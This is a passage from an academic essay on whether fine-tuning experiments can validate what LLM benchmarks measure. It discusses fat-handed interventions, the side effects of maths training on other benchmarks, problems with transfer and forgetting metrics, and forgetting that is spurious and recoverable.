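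Models can meet some of the predictions more easily than this reply implies. Larger models tend to do better on nearly every benchmark, so scores on a reasoning test and a working memory test would probably correlate positively, as predicted, whatever the two tests measured. A prediction of no correlation is harder to meet, but it could fail because of differences in model size even if both tests were good.

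A network therefore needs some predictions that wouldn't come true just because models differ in size, and manipulation tests could supply them. For example, a network can include the testable prediction that training that weakens arithmetic will lower scores on word problems more than scores on history questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) allows for this, since it accepts a nomological network, an account of a process or a causal model as a theory of a construct. Someone who shares Freiesleben's doubts about inner attributes can still use manipulation tests, as long as they draw a more modest conclusion.

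### The reply from interpretability

Defenders of the causal account can also try to show that the attributes exist. Interpretability researchers sometimes find a part inside a neural network that produces a specific behaviour. If they find such a part for arithmetic, arithmetic skill is something in the model that an experimenter can change. Freiesleben answers that the findings so far mostly concern narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and that a realist would need equally solid results for complex capabilities such as reasoning. That seems right, but it leaves the case for arithmetic much stronger than the case for reasoning or theory of mind.

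More recent work gives the realist some further support. It concerns attention heads, the units that carry information between word-pieces. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, describe earlier research that found small sets of heads whose removal badly damages one task but largely spares unrelated ones. They looked for heads whose removal would improve a task. For three models with about 3 billion weights each, they switched off each head in turn, shortlisted the ten most promising, tried switching off combinations of up to three, and tested the best combination on new questions. Scores rose for all 12 pairings of a model with a task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in one model's arithmetic score, which rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

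Nguyen and colleagues warn that such an experiment measures the effect of removing a head without revealing what the head computes. The mathematical model in their paper shows why the difference matters. It has two tasks that share an input U, which is either +1 or −1. In one task the correct answer ignores U, and in the other it includes a × U. If the network gives U a weight of w, the resulting squared errors are

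task that ignores U: w²
task that uses U: (a − w)²

The sum is smallest when w = a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in this model, training concentrates the conflicting feature in particular heads. If one head holds all of it, removing that head sets w to 0. The error then falls to 0 on the task that ignores U and rises to a² on the other task.

The head is a real internal cause of performance on both tasks, but it isn't the skill for either. So a realist has to show more than a change in score when part of a network is removed.

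### Separating the effects of several interventions

Eronen's 2018 claim that there were no tools for handling fat-handed interventions now looks too strong. Researchers in causal discovery, the study of how to infer causes from data, have found conditions under which they can learn things from several such interventions together that they couldn't learn from any one alone.

As an illustration, suppose that a benchmark score depends on the target skill, worth β points per unit, and on one other skill, worth δ points per unit. Two fine-tuning runs each change both skills:

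| | Change in target skill | Change in other skill | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | −1 | −0.5 | −18 |
| Intervention B | −0.2 | −1 | −9 |

If the effects simply add up, then

β + 0.5δ = 18
0.2β + δ = 9

Putting β = 18 − 0.5δ into the second equation gives 3.6 + 0.9δ = 9, so δ = 6 and β = 15. Together, the two runs give the right answer even though both are fat-handed. Attributing the whole fall to the target skill would give a weight of 18 from intervention A alone and 9 / 0.2 = 45 from intervention B alone.

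This works only because A and B changed the two skills in different proportions. If B had instead changed the target skill by −0.5 and the other skill by −0.25, half of what A did, the score would have fallen by 9 points and the second equation would have repeated the first. Weights of 15 and 6 would fit, but so would 18 and 0, or 12 and 12. *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments* (2026) states the general requirement as a rank condition. Here, it means that the table of changes must have at least as many independent rows as there are skills. The rows must also come from runs that affect the score only through the listed skills, which excludes a run that makes the model's answers unreadable.

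Runs with similar effects also cause trouble. If B changes the skills by −0.9 and −0.5, the score should fall by 16.5 points. If the measured fall is 15.5, the equations give weights of 25 and −14, so a one-point error makes the other skill look harmful. With the original B, measuring a fall of 8 instead of 9 would change the weights only to about 15.6 and 4.9. This sensitivity to error could be a serious practical problem if every method of suppressing arithmetic does much the same damage to other skills.

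*Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) proves related results for a harder case, in which researchers can't observe the underlying variables directly and see only data that those variables produce by combining in nonlinear ways. If every intervention targets the same group of n variables, a researcher can separate that group from everything else with n sufficiently different interventions, or n + 1 if variables outside the group influence it. This doesn't separate the group's members from one another. If none of the variables influence one another, 2n interventions that satisfy a stronger condition can separate the members too. These results assume that the researcher knows which variables each intervention targets. When the targets are completely unknown, the paper finds strong limits on what can be recovered.

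Other methods need similar knowledge. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) treats an intervention as an attempt that hits a random set of variables, and cites gene editing and Eronen's work on psychology as examples. It assumes that the experimenter knows how likely each attempt is to separate one variable from another, and can see which variables were hit. The first assumption is often reasonable in gene editing, because researchers can use the target gene's sequence to predict which other genes the tool may affect. It is much harder to predict from a set of training examples which skills fine-tuning will change.

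Researchers can sometimes learn a system's causal structure without knowing an intervention's targets. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) shows that they can learn as much about which variables influence which as they could with known targets, provided they also have data from before any intervention. But *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) gives an example in which they can work out the structure only if they know the target. *Disentangling Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (2022) shows that identifying every hidden off-target effect is impossible in general, but possible if the causal network is known and some added assumptions hold.

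Weighing one skill against another takes more than a list of what was hit. In the two-equation example, suppose that nobody measured how much intervention A changed the other skill. These are the weights that would follow from three different guesses:

| Assumed change in other skill under A | Weight of target skill (β) | Weight of other skill (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 5.4 |
| −0.5 | 15 | 6 |
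| −1 | 11.25 | 6.75 |

All three rows reproduce both falls in the score exactly, so the benchmark results can't show which guess is right. The researcher needs to measure each skill separately before and after each run. Eronen's measurement problem arises again here, because several fat-handed interventions can make up for one another's imprecision only if the researcher can find out what each one did.

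Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas (2021), in *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology*, propose an experimental design for collecting such measurements. They borrowed it from genetics, where researchers disturb one gene at a time and record the effect on all the others. In their example, people answer questions about their attitudes to eating meat, read a scenario aimed at one of those attitudes, and answer the same questions again. The experimenters repeat this for each attitude. They then look for a set of causes whose relationship to the effect stays the same whichever attitude the scenario targeted.

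The same idea provides a check on the weights of 15 and 6. Any two runs that differ will yield an exact solution, even if it is wrong. Suppose a third run changes the target skill by −0.6 and the other skill by −0.4. The score should fall by 9 + 2.4 = 11.4 points. If it falls by 17, something that isn't in the table has probably changed too, or the effects don't add up. Simple addition is doubtful for large changes anyway, because a model that can no longer read a word problem will fail it however good its arithmetic is.

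The separate measures raise the original question again, because a test of arithmetic has to be valid before anyone can use it to validate a benchmark. This circularity is less of a problem when the test is far simpler than the benchmark, as a list of bare sums requires much less English than a word problem. Eronen and Bringmann also describe how sciences start with rough concepts and revise them as results come in. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who pioneered the study of memory in the 1880s, treated it as a single thing. Later researchers distinguished several kinds, including nondeclarative memory and two forms of declarative memory, episodic and semantic. Arithmetic in language models may need to be divided too. If some training runs lower scores on long addition but not on times tables, and others do the reverse, researchers should treat these as two skills. They would then need to add a column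 to the table of changes and do at least one more run to solve for the extra weight.

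## How large the side effects are, and whether they are damage or real links between skills

Suppose a researcher trains a model on mathematics and its score on a programming benchmark rises by ten points. Programming may draw on mathematical skill, in which case a theory of either skill could have predicted the rise. Or the training may have changed something else, such as how long the model thinks before it answers. A fall could likewise come from a real link between the skills or from unrelated damage to the model.

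A manipulation test is meant to find real links between skills. Damage adds an error, γ, to the effect of those links, αβ. A table of scores shows only the sum, αβ + γ, so it can't separate damage from real links.

### Training one model on maths in three ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems and nothing else. They trained two by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model. For one, the larger model wrote in thinking mode, which produces long working with frequent backtracking, and for the other it answered more directly. They trained the third by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers.

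They then tested all three on 12 benchmarks, five of which are in the table. MATH500 has 500 maths problems, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming tasks. IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long events usually last.

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT, thinking | SFT, direct | RL |
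|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |

These are large side effects. The thinking version gained about 25 points on MATH500 and lost 27 on IFEval and nearly 30 on MC-TACO.

GPQA-Diamond looks like the best candidate for a real link. Its score rose in all three versions, and it rose most in the two that gained most on MATH500. A link is plausible because many questions in physics and chemistry need calculation.

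On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, the thinking version and the RL version scored 19 points apart, one well below the original model and the other well above it. They were within three points of each other on MATH500, so if the maths gain had driven the programming score, their programming scores should also have been close. Most of the difference must come from how the researchers trained the models. The same reasoning applies to MC-TACO, where the two SFT versions finished 28 points apart after learning from the same larger model. Their training differed only in the style of the solutions, though the thinking version also learned more maths. The extra maths is unlikely to explain its lower score, because MC-TACO tests judgements such as how long a holiday lasts.

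The models' answers give some idea of what went wrong. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, then counted the word-pieces in each answer that the original model would have ranked differently. There were 14 in the RL version's answer and 158 in an SFT version's answer, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The SFT version had carried a habit from maths solutions into a task where it was no use. In a test of whether IFEval depends on maths, that counts as damage.

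They also compared more than 20 published reasoning models from other groups. In their detailed comparison, average scores on the non-reasoning benchmarks fell for all nine SFT models and rose for five of the six RL models. These models differ in many other ways, but the pattern agrees with the controlled experiment.

### Why the Transferability Index is unstable

To summarise each model in a single number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the average relative gain on a group of benchmarks:

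gain = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The index then divides the gain on other tasks by the gain on maths:

index = 100 × (gain on other tasks) / (gain on maths)

An index of 100 means that other tasks improved as much as maths in relative terms, and a negative index means that they got worse while maths improved. The index was calculated separately for other reasoning tasks and for non-reasoning tasks.

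The index divides by the maths gain, so a small gain inflates it. The direct SFT version had an average relative gain on maths of only 18%, and its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5. On the non-reasoning tasks, it lost 45% of its score on average, compared with 65% for the thinking version. Yet its index for those tasks was about six times worse (−250.2 compared with −41.2) because it had learned less maths.

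Dividing by the original score causes a separate problem when that score is low. On ACPBench, a test of planning, the original model scored just 10.7, and the direct SFT version scored 69.3. This is a relative gain of 548%, and it dominates the average for the four benchmarks in the group. The three others are GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions. Leaving out ACPBench changes the results completely:

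| Version | Index for other reasoning, recomputed | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking | 86 | about 0 |
| SFT, direct | 742 | −25 |
| RL | 84 | 15 |

(Huan and colleagues list 68.6 for the thinking version and 79.6 for RL, but their own scores and formula give 86 and 84.)

Without ACPBench, only RL still shows any transfer to other reasoning tasks. The original model's low ACPBench score, which causes this difference, may not reflect its planning ability. A later study tested the same model on ACPBench in a different way and got 54.3.

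The sign of the index is more useful than its size, as long as the maths gain is clearly positive. For a manipulation test, though, it is better to report the change on each benchmark in points, next to the change in the target skill.

### Repeating the experiment on a second model

In the later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on almost the same maths problems as Huan and colleagues used, with much the same settings. They then gave the same training to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. In the table, ToolUse tests whether a model can call an outside program in a specified way.

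| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma before | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
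| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |

Some of the earlier results hold for Qwen. SFT again raised GPQA-Diamond and lowered LiveCodeBench and IFEval, and RL again raised LiveCodeBench. Other results differed between the two studies. SFT on thinking-mode solutions lowered MC-TACO by nearly 30 points in the first study but raised it by 17 in the second. RL left IFEval unchanged in the first but lowered it by almost 7 points in the second, so RL also causes forgetting, though usually less than SFT. RL also lowered Qwen's ToolUse score by 8 points. In one case, the model made the right call and then spoiled its answer by inventing further calls.

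Comparing Qwen with Gemma makes it even harder to infer a link between skills from a change in score. Cheng and colleagues tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside maths. RL on the same problems raised one model's score and lowered the other's on eight of these benchmarks, including ACPBench, ToolUse, GPQA-Diamond and MC-TACO, though a few of the changes were under one point. SFT lowered Gemma's score on all 14 and Qwen's on ten.

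A researcher who tested only one model could have reached opposite conclusions about whether ACPBench draws on mathematical skill, depending on the model. RL raised Qwen's mathematics and ACPBench scores by about 12 points each, which could suggest that it does, but Gemma's ACPBench score fell by 4 points, which might suggest that it doesn't.

But the Gemma results are weak evidence against a link between maths and planning. RL raised Gemma's MATH500 score by only 2 points, compared with 12 for Qwen, so there was much less change in the target skill that could affect its other scores. With such a small α, the error γ/α can easily be larger than the effect of interest. The Qwen results may also be weaker evidence for a link than they look. Qwen3-14B-Base had only its initial training, so it probably had more to gain from any practice at answering questions than Gemma, which had already been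 trained to follow instructions.

In smaller models, the side effects also depend on the starting model. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on UltraChat, a general instruction dataset, lowered one small Qwen model's GSM8K score by up to 16 points but raised a Falcon model's score on the same test.

Whether the side effect raises or lowers scores can even depend on when training stops. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) repeated the SFT experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base and tested the model after each pass through the data. These are the scores at the lower of two learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights). AIME 2024 is a maths competition, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

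| Benchmark | Before | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 28.7 | 39.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 58.6 | 69.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 40.5 | 41.6 |

Maths training appears to hurt MMLU-Pro if it stops after one pass, but to help if it continues for a second. The maths score rose throughout. Only the fall in IFEval looks the same at both points, so it is a more robust finding than the others.

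### Strategy selection

Cheng and colleagues explain the conflicting shifts by separating how a model chooses a strategy, such as checking every case or simplifying an equation, from how it carries the strategy out. In their mathematical model, RL on maths makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and some of this increase carries over to other tasks. How much carries over depends on how similarly the network represents the training problems and the other task.

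They prove that, in an idealised limit, the trained model uses only the strategies that the training problems favour most, in the same proportions as before. If the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, then its chance of solving a new problem becomes

chance after = (probability of strategies that are favoured and suitable) / (probability of all favoured strategies)

where the probabilities on the right are those of the original model. As an illustration, take two models facing the same task, where training on maths favours the same strategies in both.

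| | Suitable, favoured | Suitable, not favoured | Unsuitable, favoured | Unsuitable, not favoured | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Model 1 improves because most of the strategies it stops using were unsuitable, while Model 2 gets worse because it stops using a good strategy that happens not to be rewarded in maths. Neither model has learned or lost a skill in the ordinary sense, and both could still carry out every strategy in the table.

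In this account, supervised fine-tuning does more harm because it favours only the strategies in the solutions the model imitates, even if others would have worked on the same problems. The solutions in the experiment came from a Qwen model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that they suited the smaller Qwen better than they suited Gemma, which would explain why Gemma forgot more.

If this is right, a change in score depends on the training data and what the model tended to do before fine-tuning, as well as on the benchmark. A claim such as "ACPBench measures something that maths training improves" would have to name the model and the data. A real link would still be possible, but results from one model couldn't establish it. Damage and real links would also be harder to tell apart, because a change in strategy can come from a real similarity between two tasks and still lower the score on one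 of them.

The direct evidence for the account is limited. Cheng and colleagues gave 240 questions to the original Qwen and the RL version, collected 16 answers per question from each, and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the original model to 2.66 in the RL version. In one programming problem, the original model used three different methods, while the RL version used only one of them, a binary search, in all 16 answers. These results fit the account, but 12.7% of the RL version's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new, since 16 answers are a small sample.

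A larger gap is that all the questions came from six maths, science and programming benchmarks, and RL had raised Qwen's score on every one. According to the theory, scores fall when training suppresses a strategy that a task needs, but nobody counted strategies on IFEval or ToolUse, where scores did fall.

### Counting what changed, question by question

All of these results are averages, and an average can stay still while a great deal changes underneath. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared the same questions before and after training. They counted forgetting as the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. The change in a benchmark's score is just the difference between the two:

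change in score = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

They covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks with close to 100 subject areas.

Guessing complicates the count. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess right before the training and wrong after it, and has then forgotten nothing. On a test with k options, a pure guesser gets one answer right for every k − 1 it gets wrong. If a model's accuracy is a, the share of questions that it gets right by luck is therefore (1 − a)/(k − 1). Harmon and colleagues estimate the flips due to chance as

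chance flips = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

and subtract this from the raw count. Their example is a model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 70% on a test with four options. If no question went from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10 points, and the correction is

0.20/3 × 0.30 = 0.02

so corrected forgetting is 8 points. Their text says about 6, which doesn't follow from the formula.

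The formula itself has a weakness. It assumes that a lucky guess turns into an error at the model's overall error rate, but a model that still doesn't know the answer will guess wrong three times out of four. Suppose the training does nothing at all to a model with 80% accuracy. It knows the answers to 73.3% of the questions and guesses on the other 26.7%. If it guesses afresh each time, then

0.267 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.05

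of the questions will go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 0.20/3 × 0.20 = 0.013, which leaves 3.7 points of apparent forgetting in a model that hasn't changed.

Real models don't guess quite so randomly, so the problem may be smaller in practice. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, gives a rough idea of the noise. Harmon and colleagues think further RL left it largely unchanged, yet it shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Here are some of the corrected totals.

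| Model and training | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, 32B, further RL | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| LIMO, 32B, small set of reasoning examples | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| QwQ, 32B, large-scale reasoning training | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B, instruction tuning | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

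Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly low to moderate, and less than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. Larger models tended to forget less. These findings may not carry over to manipulation tests, which use narrow training, because many of the models studied had broad training. The two worst results in the table belong to models trained on code reasoning and on maths. Harmon and colleagues attribute the high forgetting in the code models to their narrower data and to their following instructions less well, for example by answering with a number when the test asks for a letter.

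OpenMath2 did worse even on multiple-choice maths questions, with 17.1% going from right to wrong and only 6.9% from wrong to right. Extensive maths training is unlikely to have made the model worse at maths, so something other than a loss of ability probably lowered its score. If so, its losses in other subjects may have the same cause, and would then be weak evidence of how those subjects relate to maths.

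An average score can hide large changes in individual answers. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder's overall score fell by 0.3 points, which would usually count as no change, but about one question in six had changed between right and wrong. Llama's score rose by 0.6 points because gains in some subjects outweighed losses in others. On maths it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%, while on culture, a category of questions about sports and films, it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%.

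A stable score on a control benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that fine-tuning had no side effects there. If a model still scores 70% on a history quiz after arithmetic training, the training may not have affected its answers, or it may have made 90 right answers in a thousand wrong and 90 wrong ones right.

### Why estimates of the damage differ so much

Several other studies report larger losses than Harmon and colleagues. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning lowered scores for general capabilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. The size of the loss depends heavily on what researchers test. The 33.2-point figure covers abilities such as following instructions and understanding several languages, whereas Harmon and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the two Qwen experiments, SFT also caused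 some of its largest losses in instruction-following.

*CapTrack* (2026) separates these kinds of loss in models trained for legal and medical work. Robustness and default behaviour declined more than stored knowledge, and the paper warns that tests of general knowledge capture only part of the loss. Instruction fine-tuning caused the most loss, 12.66% on average, while training on people's preferences between answers did less harm and partly reversed the loss. A researcher whose only control is a history quiz could miss most of the damage, because the quiz mainly tests stored knowledge.

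The side effects also depend on the training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that a higher learning rate could improve the new skill but led to substantial losses in earlier ones. Losses of nearly 30 points on IFEval and 3 points on a set of knowledge tests are both realistic, so a single figure for the side effects of fine-tuning is not very informative. A researcher has to measure the damage in the particular model under test.

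### What would tell damage from a real link

Damage is easier to distinguish from a real link between skills when training strengthens the target skill than when it weakens it. If a benchmark depends on arithmetic, better arithmetic should raise the score, while damage should lower it. When training weakens arithmetic, both the link and any damage should lower the score. The fall in the LiveCodeBench score after maths SFT is good evidence of damage because the maths score had gone up.

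A rise in a benchmark score can also be misleading if training on almost any subject would produce it. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, science, logic or puzzles, and the MATH500 score rose by about 20 points whichever subject was used. The paper suggests that the model had already seen a great deal of maths in its initial training and that RL on almost any subject helped it use what it knew, though it is also possible that maths depends on all three of the other subjects. Scores on logic and puzzles rose mainly after training on those subjects. A 20-point gain on MATH500 after maths training would therefore be weak evidence that the training taught the model any maths, let alone that some other benchmark depends on maths.

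Researchers can also check whether an off-target score changes with the target skill or with the harshness of the training. *Tune for Retention* fine-tuned models on three new tasks, with dozens of combinations of settings for each, and found that losses in different earlier capabilities were highly correlated across settings. If two benchmarks fall together whenever the learning rate goes up, the learning rate can explain both drops without one skill depending on the other. Researchers can test for a link by comparing runs that changed arithmetic by the same amount but did different amounts of general damage. If word-problem scores fell equally in all of them while IFEval scores varied widely, the change in arithmetic would be the better explanation for the drop in word-problem scores.

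*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found a more convincing pattern after fine-tuning models on four tasks from materials science and testing each model on all four. Two of the tasks required numerical answers: a material's band gap, which determines how well it conducts electricity, and its dielectric constant. Training on either of these improved performance on the other, while most of the remaining changes were within the noise. A real link between skills should produce this kind of specific effect, and general damage can't explain an improvement. The paper attributes the improvement to shared knowledge of how composition determines a material's properties. But because both tasks have numerical answers, the models may instead have learned to give numbers in a plausible range. Testing a third numerical task from another field would help decide between these explanations.

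Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, built a table of this kind from ten fine-tuned models and looked for a few hidden abilities, such as reasoning and arithmetic, that could explain the pattern. Such a table can suggest links nobody had thought of but can't confirm them on its own, because a shared answer format or kind of damage would produce a hidden factor just as a shared skill would.

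Side effects can be predicted more precisely when skills are defined more narrowly. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) divided reasoning into calculation, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and detecting errors. After RL on maths, models kept a fairly even profile across the five skills. After SFT, they often improved sharply at one or two, usually calculation or detecting errors, and fell below the original model on others, such as simulation and listing cases. If a model has become better at calculation and worse at listing cases, a theory of the construct should predict which benchmarks will rise and which will fall, whereas general damage would not be expected to match that prediction.

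The most detailed version of this check uses individual questions. Before the training, a researcher can mark the questions in each benchmark that need arithmetic, then compare how often the marked and unmarked questions go from right to wrong. The history quiz, for example, includes a few questions such as how many years separated two wars. If suppressing arithmetic spoils the model's answers to those questions but not its answers about who won the wars, the small fall in the quiz score is a real effect of losing arithmetic. If both kinds of answer go wrong equally often, and the marked questions are no harder than the rest, the fall is probably damage.

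## Whether a lost skill is erased or only hidden

Even when a score clearly fell because fine-tuning damaged the model, it may be unclear whether fine-tuning erased the skill from the weights or left it there in a form the model no longer uses when it answers.

Suppose a researcher trains a model on wrong sums until it gets every bare sum wrong. The training may have erased the model's arithmetic or only hidden it. If it only hid the arithmetic, the low score reflects the model's failure to access a skill it still has.

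A manipulation test requires the model to stop using arithmetic on the benchmark, which it would do whether the skill was erased or hidden in every setting. But a hidden skill can be unavailable in one setting and available in another. Suppose the model fails on bare sums after fine-tuning but still adds correctly within word problems. The measured change in the skill, α, will be large, but the GSM8K score won't change, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that GSM8K doesn't depend on arithmetic.

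The same doubt applies to skills that the training didn't target. If a model's score on a history quiz falls after arithmetic training, the model may have lost its knowledge of history, or it may still have that knowledge but no longer retrieve it when answering questions. A retrieval problem could lower its scores on every benchmark that asks questions in a similar way, regardless of what the benchmark measures.

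### Facts that return after brief retraining

The traditional explanation of forgetting is that new training overwrites what the weights held before. McCloskey and Cohen's network, whose score on its old sums fell to zero, seems to be a clear example.

But a score of zero shows only that the network no longer gives the old answers. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, point out that psychologists have long distinguished what people have stored from what they can retrieve. They also cite work from the 1980s and 1990s in which training small networks on unrelated associations brought forgotten ones back. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) is an early paper on this question in language models. Palit and colleagues report that it found a different prompt can restore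 lost capabilities. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so unless it contains examples that teach the task, the ability must have been there already.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named the phenomenon and tested for it using biographies of fictitious people, so that they knew exactly what the model had learned. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about them, and finally trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

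Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the last stage's 62,500 steps. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a copy that had lost the facts should score close to zero on the second half, however well it learned the first.

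The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of training scored 96%. The 10% is the share of answers whose first word-piece was right, while the 96% is the share that matched in full. A full match is harder, so the difference in measures can't explain the recovery.

Zheng and colleagues call this kind of drop spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task, and they write performance as the sum of alignment and knowledge. Multiplying the two would fit their results better, since a model with nearly all its knowledge but hardly any alignment scored about 10%. They also found that the first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question-answering training had, while later steps changed them in quite different directions. They interpret this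 to mean that the first 150 steps undid the question-answering training but left the facts mostly intact.

### How new facts can hide old ones

To find the mechanism, Palit and colleagues trained a model on two groups of 2,000 fictitious people, A and B, and divided the possible answers for each attribute between the groups. If Boston was among A's cities, for example, nobody in B came from Boston. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's set.

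The model's recall of A collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as training continued on the same new people, and then slowly declined. In a version with MLP layers, recall fell to 53%, recovered to 93%, then declined to 75%. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about A, so the model can't have relearned them. When recall was 12%, the model still ranked the right answer first among A's possible answers for 86% of the facts. When the new people's answers came from both shares, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

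Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a much simpler network, an associative memory, which links each fact's key (who and what the question is about) to its answer. The key of fact i is

keyᵢ = √ρ · μ + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

where the vector μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to one fact, and ρ says how much the keys have in common. (In "The hometown of [name] is", the wording is common and the name is specific.) The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, rescales h to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to give every possible answer a score. The rescaling is called normalisation, and ordinary language models do it too.

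Training on a new fact b changes W₁ so as to reduce the error on that fact. If g_b is the gradient of the error at b's hidden state, the hidden state of an old fact a moves by −g_b times the overlap between the two keys. The specific parts of different keys hardly overlap, so the overlap is about ρ for every pair. Averaging over the new facts gives, to leading order,

rate of change of hₐ ≈ −ρ ḡ

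where ḡ is the average gradient. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden states move together, in the same direction and at the same speed. Because the new answers all belong to B's share, this common shift favours B's answers.

Suppose that for one old fact the model gives Boston, the correct answer, a score of 9, the next-best answer in A's share 6, and the best answer in B's share 5. A shift that adds 5 to every answer in B's share raises the best of them to 10, so the model answers wrongly. But Boston still leads the next-best answer in A's share by 3 points.

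Normalisation explains why the shift later reverses. Suppose that the part of a hidden state that identifies the individual fact has length 3. With no shift, it makes up the whole state. A shift of length 4 at right angles to it gives a total length of 5, so after rescaling, the individual part has only 3/5 of its former length. At first this helps with the new facts, because the model is confidently wrong about them and the shift weakens its wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift weakens its right answers instead, and further training reduces the shift. If s is the length of the shift, σ the length of the individual part and d the number of dimensions, then approximately

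rate of change of s = ρ√d · σ(σM₁ − sM₂) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here M₁ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions, and M₂ measures the same for the individual parts. M₂ starts negative, which makes the shift grow. Later M₁ is close to zero and M₂ is positive, so the shift shrinks. Without normalisation the rate is just ρM₁, so there is no term to reverse the shift. In that case the simulated network never recovered its old facts.

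The slow erosion occurs because training also moves each old hidden state a little in its own direction, and nothing reverses these movements. At the lowest point of the collapse, the simple network recalled 17% of A's facts, and removing the shared part of the change in W₁ raised this to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised recall from 55% to only 91%, so some of the forgetting was real by then.

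### Removing one direction from a pretrained model's updates

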